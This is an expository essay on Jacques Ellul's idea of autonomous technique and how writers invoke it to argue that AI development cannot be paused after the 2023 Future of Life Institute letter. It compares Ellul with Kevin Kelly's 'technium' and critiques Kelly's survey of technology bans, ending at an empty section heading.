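# Jacques Ellul's "autonomous technique" and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

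## What did Ellul mean by autonomous technique, and did he think it could be resisted?

In a 1954 book, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) argued that the methods modern societies use to get things done efficiently had begun to develop by their own logic, beyond the control of politics and morality. He called this "autonomous technique." Writers on artificial intelligence returned to the book after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Ellul seemed to many of them to have explained why nobody would stop training such systems.

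Ellul spent almost his whole life in Bordeaux, where he taught the history and sociology of institutions. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, traces his thought to two discoveries of the early 1930s: Marx, who explained to him why his father was out of work, and Protestant Christianity, which addressed the questions Marx had not. From Marx he took the aim of finding the one fact that organizes a society, but he thought that fact was no longer capital. His three books on technique are *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954; published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964), *The Technological System* (1977), and *The Technological Bluff* (1988).

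Ellul defined technique as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. The term covers machines such as lathes, but also production schedules, advertising campaigns and methods of teaching children to read. The English titles of his books obscure this broad meaning. A translator's note in *The Technological Bluff* explains that French uses *la technique* for the methods and *la technologie* for the study of them. But the English version of the 1977 book uses "technology" where Ellul means technique, so the word has that broader sense in quotations from it.

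People have always had techniques, in the sense of regular procedures for getting a result, such as striking a flint for a spark. Ellul argued that their place in life changed. As Heystee (2023) summarizes in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, older techniques were local and few, nobody worked systematically at improving them, and custom and religion decided where they applied. Then, around the end of the eighteenth century, five things came together: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reorganized, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities everywhere. Ellul treated this as a coincidence. He did not claim that a law of history had made the technical society inevitable from the start, which matters when judging whether he was a determinist.

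### The six traits

Ellul listed eight characteristics of modern technique and set two aside, rationality and artificiality, because other writers had covered them. The remaining six build on one another.

Ellul starts with automatism, by which he means that once engineers or managers have measured the available methods, the most efficient one prevails without anyone deciding on it, just as nobody decides that four is greater than three. A choice made on other grounds is, to that extent, not technical. Ellul granted that such choices still occur, but thought that organizations steadily eliminate them.

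The second trait is self-augmentation. Each advance creates problems and opportunities that prompt further advances, and the number of people working on them also grows, so progress needs neither genius nor an overall plan. Ellul thought this growth was geometric rather than arithmetic, and irreversible within a given civilization. He gives an example in the last chapter of *The Technological Society*. Technicians had noticed that human beings were poorly suited to the technical world, and proposed "thinking machines" to mediate between people and their surroundings. These machines would add another layer of technique to remedy the effects of existing technique, and Ellul called them "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more."

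Ellul used "unity", or "monism" in the English translation, to mean that all techniques share the same character whatever their purpose, so nobody can keep the good ones and drop the bad. The linking of techniques means that one method needs others around it to work. Factories required housing nearby, and the crowded cities that resulted required traffic systems. Matlack gives the newer example of American school testing, which brought in publishers, scoring technology, data analysts and laws, all of them now independent of any teacher or family.

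Universalism means that technique spreads both across the world, bringing with it the social conditions it needs, and across activities, until no field is left to habit or taste. The sixth trait, autonomy, follows from the other five. Ellul concluded that if methods are selected automatically, lead to further methods, form a connected whole and spread everywhere, then technique has become a reality with its own laws, and political programmes or moral objections from outside no longer determine its course.

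Ellul wrote as if technique itself acts, demands and refuses, and this has misled people. Heystee points out that technique exists only in what people and machines do, and that Ellul did not literally believe it was a separate being. One can nearly always rewrite his sentences with engineers, officials and consumers as their subjects. His claim is then about how people behave once efficiency is the only standard they accept, which is easier to test.

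### The bomb, and two borrowed maxims

Atomic energy was Ellul's main example of the unity of technique. He argued that physicists could not have skipped the bomb and gone straight to power stations, as many people in the 1950s wished they had, because the bomb was the simplest use of nuclear energy. In his account, a bomb only has to release the energy all at once, while industrial use requires solving the same problems and several more, chiefly how to keep the reaction steady. He also thought that a state that had the bomb in the meantime would be drawn to use it, because people use whatever is technically available, without regard to good or evil.

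The history fits the first half of this argument badly. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. Control was a step toward the bomb, because the reactors that followed made plutonium for weapons. The history better supports Ellul's claim that useful electric power came later and was harder to achieve, but that order does not show that a government determined to have nuclear electricity without the bomb would have failed.

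At this point in the book, Ellul quotes a remark now often attributed to him: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Jacques Soustelle, an ethnologist and Gaullist politician, said this about the atomic bomb in May 1960, three months after France first tested one. Ellul must therefore have added the line after the original 1954 edition. He called it a master phrase for all technical evolution. He thought it accurately described how people think and act, and he deplored that they did so. In later work he also cites "Gabor's law", the maxim of the physicist Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, that whatever can be made will be made.

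Ellul's own evidence contradicts a literal reading of the two maxims, on which no technical possibility ever goes unused. In *The Technological System* he accepts L. Siegel's finding that most of the devices used in the electronic battlefield in Vietnam had been known for a long time and came to dominate only when President Nixon's doctrine called for automation everywhere. Ellul adds that an arsenal always holds more techniques than anyone can employ at once, and that politicians choose among them.

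### Autonomy from politics and the economy

Ellul uses "autonomy" to make two claims, which need different evidence. The practical claim is that governments and markets do not determine the direction of technical development. The moral claim is that people no longer accept any standard for judging it.

He complained that critics had read the practical claim as absolute. In *The Technological System*, he answered by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it pleases, because it has neighbours and treaties, but is still not a colony. Technique is autonomous in the same qualified way. Political decisions and economic crises constrain it, and lack of money can block a line of research altogether. He wrote that a government decision "could halt technological progress," but he denied that the halt would last. He thought politics would lose a conflict with technique, and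 that the decision would in the end be ruinous for politics itself.

Ellul argues that when a state "decides", the decision originates with experts. He reports that Soviet planners had come to accept that scientific forecasting must precede the plan, which left the politicians to ratify what specialists had found possible and useful. He also argues that a state, as an organization of power, will hardly ever choose less technique, because technique supplies power. In one of his examples, ideology made no difference to the experts' advice. Peru turned to the Soviet Union in 1968 for help with the rich but difficult copper deposits at Cuajone. After studying them carefully, the Soviet experts advised the Peruvians to give the work to the Americans, who alone had the means to mine the deposits properly.

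Ellul says that when politicians overrule the technicians, the result is generally a disaster, but his evidence is weaker than his tone suggests. His examples include the choice of a type of nuclear reactor, the preference for oil over coal and hydroelectric dams, political interference in France's atomic energy agency, and a Japanese ministry that took over a working rocket programme and spoiled it. In these cases, governments backed the wrong technique or managed one badly. To show that a deliberate halt must fail, he would need a case where a government gave up a technique on purpose and suffered for it, and none of these examples fits.

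Ellul concedes a little more to economics. Growth depends on technique, and technique depends on investment, increasingly so as research becomes more expensive. But in his view money can only permit or obstruct technical progress, never determine, provoke or dominate it, and a change of economic system would alter very little. He argues at length against the French Marxist Benjamin Coriat, who held that the owners of capital choose the techniques that raise profit and strengthen their control over workers. Ellul's best reply is that the Soviet Union abolished private capital and still ended up with much the same techniques and effects. Coriat's reply was that the Soviet Union was not socialist, which Ellul found a bit too convenient.

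### Autonomy from morality

The moral claim has five parts in *The Technological System*. First, technical progress does not aim at any moral ideal. Second, technicians do not admit moral judgement into their work. Third, they do not accept that a moral reason could stop it. Fourth, people in general regard anything scientific or technical as legitimate in itself. Fifth, technique supplies its own morality, in which the virtues are precision, hard work and cooperation, and inefficiency is the worst fault.

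Ellul cites a 1961 survey by a French ministry, in which science students at the *grandes écoles*, the elite professional schools, were almost unanimous that philosophy had no value, and found the study of French useful mainly for writing reports. He also cites the biologist Jacques Monod, who told the Collège de France in 1967 that modern unhappiness came from clinging to old values, and that an ethics with objective knowledge as its highest good should replace them. These examples show that some scientists thought as Ellul said they did, but not that all scientists must.

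Ellul himself gives counter-examples. French law at the time prohibited some medical experiments on human beings even if the subject had consented. Ellul reports that technicians condemned the law as an obstacle to progress, but he does not say that it had yielded to them. In the same chapter, he mentions the biologists around Paul Berg, who called for a halt to certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, that discussed the issue. He takes the example from the historian Krzysztof Pomian. It interests him because these scientists wanted to stop the research itself, while others only asked politicians to apply the results more wisely. Ellul saw this as a sign that science had lost its innocence. He does not ask whether the halt worked, or whether it is consistent with his later statement that technique cannot bear being stopped for a moral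 reason.

Ellul's comment on the saying "You can't stop progress" is his most useful passage for the dispute over whether AI can be stopped. He wrote that people who repeat it really mean "we have to participate in it," not that stopping is impossible. In his view, the saying turns technique into a moral value, so that whatever supports it is good and whatever hampers it is bad. He was irritated to find it at the end of a book on growth by the economist Alfred Sauvy, who was known for demolishing received ideas. Ellul thought that believing in inevitability was one way people hand over their judgement, and he counted this belief among the causes of technique's autonomy.

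### What could still be governed

In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, for a week on technology and human affairs. Ellul did not attend but sent a long essay, which became a subject of dispute. According to Matlack, the essay distinguished single technologies from technique as a whole. People govern single technologies all the time when they operate machines, build roads and print newspapers. But the whole complex of methods has outgrown them, because each act of control, such as setting up a safety inspectorate, uses further methods and so enlarges the complex.

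This distinction limits the claims Ellul can be quoted to support. A country that bans a product, or scientists who abandon a line of experiment, have governed one technology, and Ellul's essay does not rule this out. He questions whether doing so changes the direction of technique as a whole. The distinction also makes his thesis hard to test, since any successful restraint can count as a restraint on only a part. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested at the conference that the notion of technique was too broad, and its breadth matters most here.

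Ellul makes his bluntest statement about the technical world at the opening of the last chapter of *The Technological Society*: "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." His foreword to the revised American edition is less fatalistic. It describes his forecast as conditional, an account of where the present course probably leads if nothing disturbs it. He does not deny that individuals act or have some inner freedom, but he says that such acts do not show up at the level of generality on which he is working, much as national death rates do not show what any one patient decided.

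He then names three things that would change the course of technical development. A general war might destroy so much that no technical society survived it, or God might intervene. Or enough people might become fully aware of what the technical world was doing to their personal and spiritual life, and resolve to assert their freedom by upsetting its development. People could set out to do only the last of these, and it would take far more than a law or a treaty. Still, Ellul says plainly that it would prove his forecast wrong.

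In his later ethical writing, Ellul described that resolve as "non-power", an agreement among human beings not to do everything they are able to do. It differs from weakness because the person or society has the means to act and chooses not to use them. This directly rejects Soustelle's sentence, and it would make no sense for Ellul to propose it if he believed that sentence was a law of nature. He also acted as if resistance had a point. He served briefly on Bordeaux's city council after the war and came away convinced that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy, but he later campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism.

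### Feenberg's objection and Gertz's reply

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks that Ellul leaves out the people who make technology. He groups Ellul with Martin Heidegger among those who treat technology as having a fixed character of its own, and objects that designs result from human decisions that could have gone differently. He often cites Minitel, the French network of home terminals. Its planners meant it to deliver information, but its users turned it into a way to message each other. If users can remake a system after its engineers have finished it, efficiency did not determine the result.

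Nolen Gertz, also a philosopher of technology, replies that this misreads Ellul, whose subject was what people do and fail to do. Much of the text supports Gertz. In *The Technological System*, Ellul says that people themselves become believers in technique and grant it supremacy by accepting it as legitimate. He denies that morality and technique are "two personified divinities" who fought until one won. On this reading, technique is autonomous because people continually give up their control over it, though they could in principle stop. Both the awakening Ellul imagines in the foreword and his ethics of non-power assume that people could do so.

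But Feenberg can answer nearly every passage Gertz cites with another from Ellul. In the same book, Ellul holds that the effect of political and economic revolutions on the technical system is "practically nil", and that outside influence always comes second to technique's internal development. His treatment of government decisions is stronger evidence for Feenberg's reading. If a government follows its experts, Ellul attributes the decision to them and therefore to technique, and if it overrules them, he classes the decision as a political blunder. Neither kind of decision can then count as a society steering its own technical development, and Ellul reaches that result by classifying the decisions before he looks at what any of them achieved.

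## How is Ellul cited to argue that AI development cannot be paused?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause should include every key developer and be open to outside verification, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols for designing advanced systems.

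The request was narrower than the headlines suggested. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that very few organizations could train the systems the letter covered. A pause could apply to training runs that exceeded a set amount of computation, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a system's power. The institute also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but kept going for fear of their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would ease that pressure.

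More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Anthony Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), but the laboratories did not stop and no government imposed the moratorium. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described AI work as "still charging ahead," though the debate had made the public more uneasy and serious fears about AI more normal to voice. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom."

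Writers who use Ellul to explain this outcome draw one or more of three conclusions from him, sometimes in a single passage: that developers will ignore calls for a pause, that no pause could work even if people seriously attempted one, or that a pause on AI would leave technique as a whole intact. The conclusions are independent of one another, and Ellul's books support them to very different degrees.

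### The prediction that developers will ignore the calls

Vandenbroeck makes the prediction most directly in *Société technicienne*, a comparison of Ellul with the German-American theologian Paul Tillich. She writes that the letter led to nothing, and that these two Protestant thinkers, especially Ellul, could probably have predicted this. She does not spell out the reasoning, but it appears in her epigraph, a passage from *La Technique*. Ellul says that modern people face fast-changing problems that need urgent answers, often as a matter of life and death. Once somebody has found an answer, people use it without having time to measure its repercussions, most of which are unimaginable. The more they notice how every field is connected with every other, the less time they have to measure them.

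This passage fits the dispute better than the familiar maxims that whatever is possible is necessary. The signatories wanted time to study the effects of AI, and Ellul argues that people under pressure will not use their time that way.

A more quotable sentence near the end of the paper comes from Tillich's *Systematic Theology*, which Vandenbroeck credits in a note. Tillich writes that nobody can change the situation merely by declaring that production must stop or by telling scientists to stop their research. Because the sentence directly follows a quotation from Ellul, a hasty reader could easily attribute it to him. Tillich's claim is also weaker than it first seems, since he says only that a declaration is not enough. Ellul knew from the biologists' appeal of 1974 that scientists sometimes do tell each other to stop.

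Heystee makes the same prediction as part of a larger argument. People may call for a pause or for a better kind of AI, but the social forces behind its development "do not listen to such calls and arguments." On this account, whoever adopts the more efficient method wins wars and sells more goods, which gives everyone else a reason to adopt it. Heystee points out that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, expects developers to follow much the same logic even at the expense of human safety.

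The prediction was correct about 2023, but this is weak evidence for Ellul's theory. The letter was a request, with no penalty attached, to companies with a great deal to lose. Tegmark expected them to refuse, but he based this on competition between the companies, not on a theory of technique. If each company continues because its rivals do, an agreement that bound all of them would remove that reason. If the people in these companies recognize no standard except efficiency, they would look for ways around the agreement. The failure of a voluntary letter is consistent with both explanations.

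Some of the letter's signatories were themselves technicians, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Their complaint that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control their own systems was partly about engineering. Ellul's claim that technicians reject moral limits is little help in predicting how they will respond to colleagues who tell them that the product is unreliable.

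In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the main AI developers, temporarily paused training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had found that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy, which committed it to pause development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. The announcement also followed a cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI said Astra had played no part in it. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. It called the pause "pacing model development," and Fortune noted that the phrase echoed a public letter in which safety experts had called for coordinated pacing between countries.

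An unqualified prediction that developers will never pause is therefore false. The pause does not refute a more careful version, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work, for two weeks, under a condition it had set itself. Ellul would have accepted that a company might stop to fix a fault in its product, but he doubted that it would stop because someone outside the company had judged the product undesirable.

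### The claim that no pause could work

Heystee predicts that developers will refuse to pause, and also argues that as long as people live in a technological society, their ability to limit or direct technical development "will be marginal at best." Heystee supports this with Ellul's example of the atomic bomb, adding that nobody could have put off the bomb or nuclear energy indefinitely, despite the danger, and expects AI to follow the same course.

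The word "indefinitely" matters here because the signatories asked for only six months. A person can believe every feasible system will eventually exist and still think a delay is possible and useful, for instance because it would give safety research time to catch up. Ellul did not rule out a temporary halt by a government, and Heystee reports his remark that particular fields stall now and then, which he saw as exceptions to a general acceleration. A six-month pause on one kind of training run is well within what he conceded, though he would have denied that it could last or change much.

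In a footnote, Heystee also concedes that individuals can still resist, and that if enough people made a stand they could change the direction of society "in an unforeseeable way." This is the general awakening that Ellul describes in his foreword. Heystee's main text, which treats human influence as marginal, therefore describes a society in which it has not happened. The footnote gives the pause campaign little support, because a moratorium is meant to achieve a result chosen in advance, and Ellul says only that the result would be unforeseeable. But it does mean that Ellul can't be cited for the view that AI will go ahead whatever people decide.

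Whether AI development can be paused also depends on what drives the research. Heystee applies Ellul's idea of self-augmentation and says that image recognition and language processing arose because earlier techniques had produced more data than anyone could handle, not because of curiosity or money. Azaïs, who also relies on Ellul in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, gives a different history. He says that the pioneers of the 1950s, among them Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, hoped to build a machine equal to human intelligence long before the technology gave them reason to think they could. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, supports him. It states the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and does not mention a backlog of data.

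Heystee may still be right about why companies and governments later adopted these methods widely. But if an ambition started the research and still sustains it, people could give up that ambition. A need created by earlier machines would be harder to remove, because the data would remain even after everyone changed their minds.

Ellul's own text is most often quoted for what he called the principal law of the age, which says in the English translation that everything technical is "necessarily used as soon as it is available," with no distinction between good and evil. Vandenbroeck and Azaïs both cite this law and connect it with Gabor's maxim. The law concerns the use of techniques that people already have, whereas a pause on training would apply before the system exists. Anyone who took the law literally would have a reason to support the letter, because the months before training would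 be the last time a refusal could do any good.

Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, a paper on software that records and summarizes medical consultations, attributes to Ellul a broader claim, a dynamic in which "every technical possibility demands realisation simply because it is possible." This paraphrase is close to the maxims Ellul borrowed from Soustelle and Gabor and, like them, is wrong if read as a law without exceptions. Brosnahan does not discuss pausing AI. He mainly contrasts Ellul with the American historian Lewis Mumford, who divided technology into democratic and totalitarian kinds and thought that people could still turn it toward the democratic kind. On Brosnahan's reading, Ellul denied that a democratic kind was possible.

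Popular summaries are even blunter. RealClearBooks' *The Philosopher Who Foresaw AI*, which introduces a May 2026 article by Christopher Hoffman, credits Ellul with arguing that technology "had broken free from human control and would one day enslave us." The first half summarizes autonomy fairly, but the second turns it into a prophecy. Ellul thought the loss of freedom had already occurred, and he made his forecast conditional. A reader who knew only the summary would reasonably conclude that asking for a pause was pointless.

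The best evidence against the claim is a passage from *The Technological System* that Azaïs quotes. Ellul says that no technology, however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that "if these conditions are not present, then technology will be abortive." Training the largest AI systems takes specialized chips, a lot of electricity and a lot of money. If a government withheld these, Ellul's sentence implies that the work would fail. He thought governments very unlikely to do so, but that is a judgement about their motives. Azaïs compares the autonomy Ellul describes to a moving train that would be difficult to stop or steer, and the text supports little more than that.

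### The claim that a pause would leave technique intact

Ellul's work most strongly supports the idea that a successful pause would change less than its advocates hope. This follows from the distinction Matlack reports between single technologies and technique as a whole. A laboratory might stop training a model, but its staff, customers and regulators would keep looking for the most efficient way to do everything else.

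Azaïs applies this to the letter itself. He argues that the proposed moratoria, the European and American legislation, and research on "alignment" (getting AI systems to do what people intend) all help integrate AI into society by deciding which uses are acceptable and making it legal and normal. He finds it contradictory to build systems so powerful that nobody understands them and then impose rules on them, as if this restored the control that the builders had given up.

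The Future of Life Institute's own answers support the Ellulian argument more than its staff may have intended. Asked whether anything like a pause had happened before, the institute cited the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and said that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress." The institute offered this as reassurance, but for an Ellulian it comes close to admitting that a halt is one more method for getting the technology accepted. OpenAI's two-week halt in 2026 fits the same description, because its purpose was to develop safeguards and then continue.

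Heystee reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would have to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of runaway AI widely known, considers ways of physically confining a dangerous system. Confinement makes sense for a particular machine, but Ellul's technique is spread across schools, offices, hospitals and armies, and consists largely of what trained people do all day, so there is nothing to switch off. Heystee therefore calls technique "out of control" and avoids the word "rogue," which would suggest an enemy. Most people cooperate willingly because efficiency seems to help them get what they want.

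The English writer Paul Kingsnorth makes a similarly broad critique. In the book review *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, Repp explains that Kingsnorth uses "Machine" to mean the sum of the cultural forces that make up modernity, rather than AI or any other device. Kingsnorth gives as much space to cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as to AI. Repp finds the vision slightly vague, much as Piel found Ellul's concept too broad. If the target is modernity, a six-month halt to a few training runs would hardly affect it, but the same is true of almost any other measure a legislature could pass.

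Azaïs also argues that the letter could do harm. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. Ellul had written in *The Technological System* that frightening fiction about machines reconciles people to real technology, which seems acceptable because it looks nothing like the monster, and that people then take refuge in it. In the same way, Azaïs argues, the story of a machine that escapes its makers moves the loss of control into the future, where nobody can do anything about it, while employers, courts and police forces adopt AI systems that look harmless by comparison. His account of how attention works is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people who read the letter became less critical of AI at work or in the courts. The poll responses that Axios mentions show growing concern about AI, but not which uses people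 were worried about.

None of this is an argument against pausing. The signatories wanted to lower the risk from a few very powerful systems, and a pause could do that even if schools and offices stayed as they were. Heystee accepts this and is willing to defer to the technical experts on how likely a catastrophe is. A person who fears extinction could agree with everything Ellul says about technique and still sign the letter. Someone who cites Ellul to show that a pause would be pointless is judging it by his aim instead of the signatories'.

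### Ellul against inevitability

Some of Ellul's readers instead cite him to attack the belief that AI is inevitable. Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, reviews a new anthology of Ellul's work and the proceedings of a 2024 conference in Bordeaux. He reads Ellul as a call to wake up and see clearly when others present a technology as inescapable. The editor of both volumes, Patrick Chastenet, a political scientist and friend of Ellul's, asks people to "desacralize" AI, that is, to stop treating it as something holy that they may not refuse. This fits Ellul's complaint that "You can't stop progress" is a moral demand disguised as a fact.

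Azaïs reaches the same conclusion. He opens his essay with a passage in which Ellul says that changing the direction of technology would take "a tremendous effort," beginning with the recognition that technology is not neutral. Ellul would hardly describe this effort if he thought it could achieve nothing. Azaïs thinks the one real choice about AI is whether to treat technique as sacred. He admits that he is going beyond Ellul here, since he thinks AI leaves more room for choice and responsibility than Ellul's account of technique suggested.

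These readers draw on a side of Ellul that the arguments about pausing mostly leave out. According to a Commonweal article on Ellul and AI, Jacob Van Vleet and Jacob Marques Rollison divide his work into sociological books, which have led academics to dismiss him as a fatalist, and theological books about hope. Vandenbroeck is unusual in using both. She says Ellul could have predicted the letter's failure, and she closes with his advice to "profane" technique by deliberately choosing what is inefficient, such as prayer, contemplation, slowness and time with other people.

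That advice is of little use to anyone drafting a moratorium. Caraco says Ellul's work lends itself more to individual than to collective action, and praying more and working more slowly does not stop a training run. Still, Ellul thought any real change would have to begin with what ordinary people were willing to accept, and the letter had some effect there, rather than in the laboratories. By November 2026 Caraco could write that AI aroused more fear and protest than hope, even in the United States. Ellul had in mind an awakening to what technique had already done to people's inner lives. Fear of AI is not yet that awakening, and people who are afraid of a machine may just ask the experts for a safer one.

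## How does Kevin Kelly's "technium" differ from Ellul's technique?

Kevin Kelly, an American writer who helped found *Wired* magazine, agrees with Ellul that technology has become partly autonomous, but he welcomes that autonomy. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) calls the whole self-reinforcing system of technologies the "technium." Both men use the word "autonomous," so readers can easily confuse their arguments, as Kelly himself has.

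Kelly's technium includes machines, software, law, art, social institutions and philosophical ideas. He coined the word because "culture" leaves out the way inventions lead to further inventions, and "technology" can mean a single device. He also considered the French word *technique*, but thought it meant only "the society and culture of tools" and left out the idea of a system that reinforces itself. Ellul's technique does include much the same idea, which he called self-augmentation. Kelly's endnote for the definition cites the American historian David Nye and does not cite Ellul.

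Ellul appears in neither the index nor the reading list of Kelly's book. The list begins with *Autonomous Technology* (1977) by Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who drew heavily on Ellul. But about a year before the book came out, Kelly wrote in *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on his blog The Technium, that nobody had described technology's autonomy more clearly or with more alarm than Ellul. He quoted *The Technological Society* several times and said that by *la technique* Ellul "meant what I mean by the technium." In the book, he instead gives a long chapter to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who claimed to have read Ellul's book five times. Kelly quotes Kaczynski's argument that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, an argument Ellul had made forty years earlier.

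### What the system is and what drives it

Ellul's technique is limited to efficient methods, whereas Kelly's technium includes anything useful that a mind produces. Kelly puts a Shakespeare sonnet in the same category as Google's search engine. Under Ellul's definition, a person can still do something that isn't technique, such as praying. Kelly's definition leaves hardly anything outside the technium from which to judge it.

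They also disagree about the cause. Ellul's explanation is historical and starts at the end of the eighteenth century, whereas Kelly traces the technium to the big bang. He thinks matter and energy tend to form increasingly complex structures, first atoms and stars, then living things and minds, and finally technology, which he regards as an extension of biological evolution. Ellul complained that technique had reduced the human being to a slug dropped into a slot machine, while Kelly cheerfully told Orion magazine that one could call humans "the sexual organs of technology."

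In the blog post, Kelly gives four reasons for technology's autonomy. Large systems are hard to change, as with the American electrical grid, whose voltages and frequencies engineers settled around 1900. Devices create new needs, as when a mobile phone requires a charger and then apps. Engineers design machines to run unattended. The most important reason for Kelly is self-organization, meaning that order can arise among many interacting parts without a central plan.

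Kelly supports this with a computer simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, which combined simple logic circuits at random and kept the useful ones as components for later combinations. It eventually produced a circuit that could add eight-bit numbers, though the chance of all the parts coming together in one step was one in 10 to the power of 177,554. The simulation explains how complicated inventions can accumulate without anyone planning them, and why people seldom have to start again from nothing. But a program can only keep useful circuits if it has a test of usefulness. In a society, people decide what counts as useful, so Kelly's explanation still depends on the human judgement he wanted to leave out.

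### Simultaneous invention

Kelly's main evidence for a fixed path is that inventors often invent the same thing independently. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974, 46 percent believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 percent said three or more times. Adam Jaffe of Brandeis University studied patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions and found that in 45 percent of them, both sides had a working model within six months of each other. This last figure is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because Jaffe looked only at inventions that were already known to be near-simultaneous.

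The most relevant case for Ellul's argument is nuclear energy. Six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently found a formula used in designing chain reactions. Four treated it only as theory. Two used it in experiments, and one of those two went on to build a bomb. Kelly concludes that somebody was bound to find the formula, but that what each country did with it was not predetermined. This is more careful than Ellul's treatment of the bomb because it separates knowing how something works from deciding to build it.

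Kelly concludes from such cases that kinds of technology are inevitable but their particular forms are not. In his view, the telephone and the internet had to come, but the iPhone did not. The inventor Danny Hillis roughly estimated for him that for every ten thousand people who think of a possibility, a thousand imagine how to do it, a hundred work out the details, ten make a working device, and one persuades the world to adopt it. The more specific the invention, the more it depends on what particular people decide.

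Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are rarely indispensable. If one AI laboratory stopped, others would probably make the same discoveries, which supports the argument that a pause by one company achieves little. But simultaneous invention does not show what would happen if every laboratory had to stop. The inventors in Kelly's examples had similar tools and goals, and mostly nobody was trying to stop them. His examples also omit things that people could have invented but never did.

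Kelly distinguishes two senses of "inevitable." In the weak sense, somebody will eventually build one of almost anything that can be built. In the strong sense, a technology becomes widespread regardless of what billions of people choose. His example is the Picturephone, which AT&T introduced in 1964 and dropped ten years later. It had about 500 subscribers at its peak. Video calls returned decades later on home computers. Kelly admits that this history supports both the view that the picture phone was inevitable and the view that it was not.

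He then weakens even the strong sense with an analogy from the journalist Robert Wright. A poppy seed is designed to become a plant, but many end up on bagels. Inevitability in this sense is "a direction more than a destiny," so a particular technology may never arrive. He also concedes that people affect the pace. He thinks even a worldwide Soviet-style state could not have stopped Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, but guesses that each doubling might have taken five years instead of two. Someone who wants to delay AI could accept all of this.

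Kelly and Ellul disagree about which part of technological development is fixed. Ellul thinks efficiency usually settles the details, but the development as a whole depends on beliefs that people could give up. In Kelly's view, physics and self-organization set the overall course, and people choose the details.

### Technologies that societies gave up

Kelly also argues that societies almost never abandon a working technology unless they have something better. The blog post lists four exceptions: Greek fire (a Byzantine weapon that burned on water), an astronomical calculator from ancient Greece, a medical encyclopedia by the physician al-Razi, and the gun in Japan. The gun is the only one that people decided to stop using. The other three disappeared through secrecy or neglect, so they are weak evidence of whether a society can give up a technology on purpose. The recipe for Greek fire,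 for example, was a military secret known to only a few people and was lost in the Middle Ages.

Kelly's survey of prohibitions is more relevant. He and a research librarian, Michele McGinnis, collected the data in 2004, and he published the results in another blog post, *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), and later in the book. He looked for every official ban that a nation, a religious group or a whole culture had placed on a specific technology in the last thousand years. He excluded local bans and technologies that people had simply ignored, which left about 40 cases.

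Kelly then plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and found that later bans were shorter. Ming China banned exploration ships for three centuries, while the French scribes' guild kept printing out of Paris for only twenty years. He concludes that societies can postpone a technology but cannot stop it.

The chart cannot support that conclusion, because Kelly included only bans that had already ended. A ban imposed in 1850 and still in force in 2004 would not appear in it.

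The same choice could make bans appear to get shorter over time. A ban that began in 1204 could appear on the chart with any length up to 800 years, but one that began in 1954 could appear only if it lasted 50 years or less. The longest possible bar therefore shrinks as the starting date approaches the present, even if governments have become no quicker to lift bans. A fair test would include bans still in force and count each as having lasted at least until 2004.

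The durations are also uncertain, since Kelly puts the length of Japan's gun ban at one century in the 2006 post, two in *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* and three in the book. He thinks 40 bans in a thousand years is very few, but this is evidence of how seldom societies try to ban technologies, not of how often those attempts fail. And he did not measure whether the bans worked while they lasted, which he says is a much harder question.

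The survey does show that many official bans have ended, sometimes after a long time, and Kelly's examples show that a technology banned in one place can spread elsewhere. In 1299 Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, while the rest of Italy adopted them. This is a problem for a country that wants to stop AI on its own. The examples are much weaker evidence against a six-month pause, since Kelly himself concludes that postponement works.

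### Whether more technology is better

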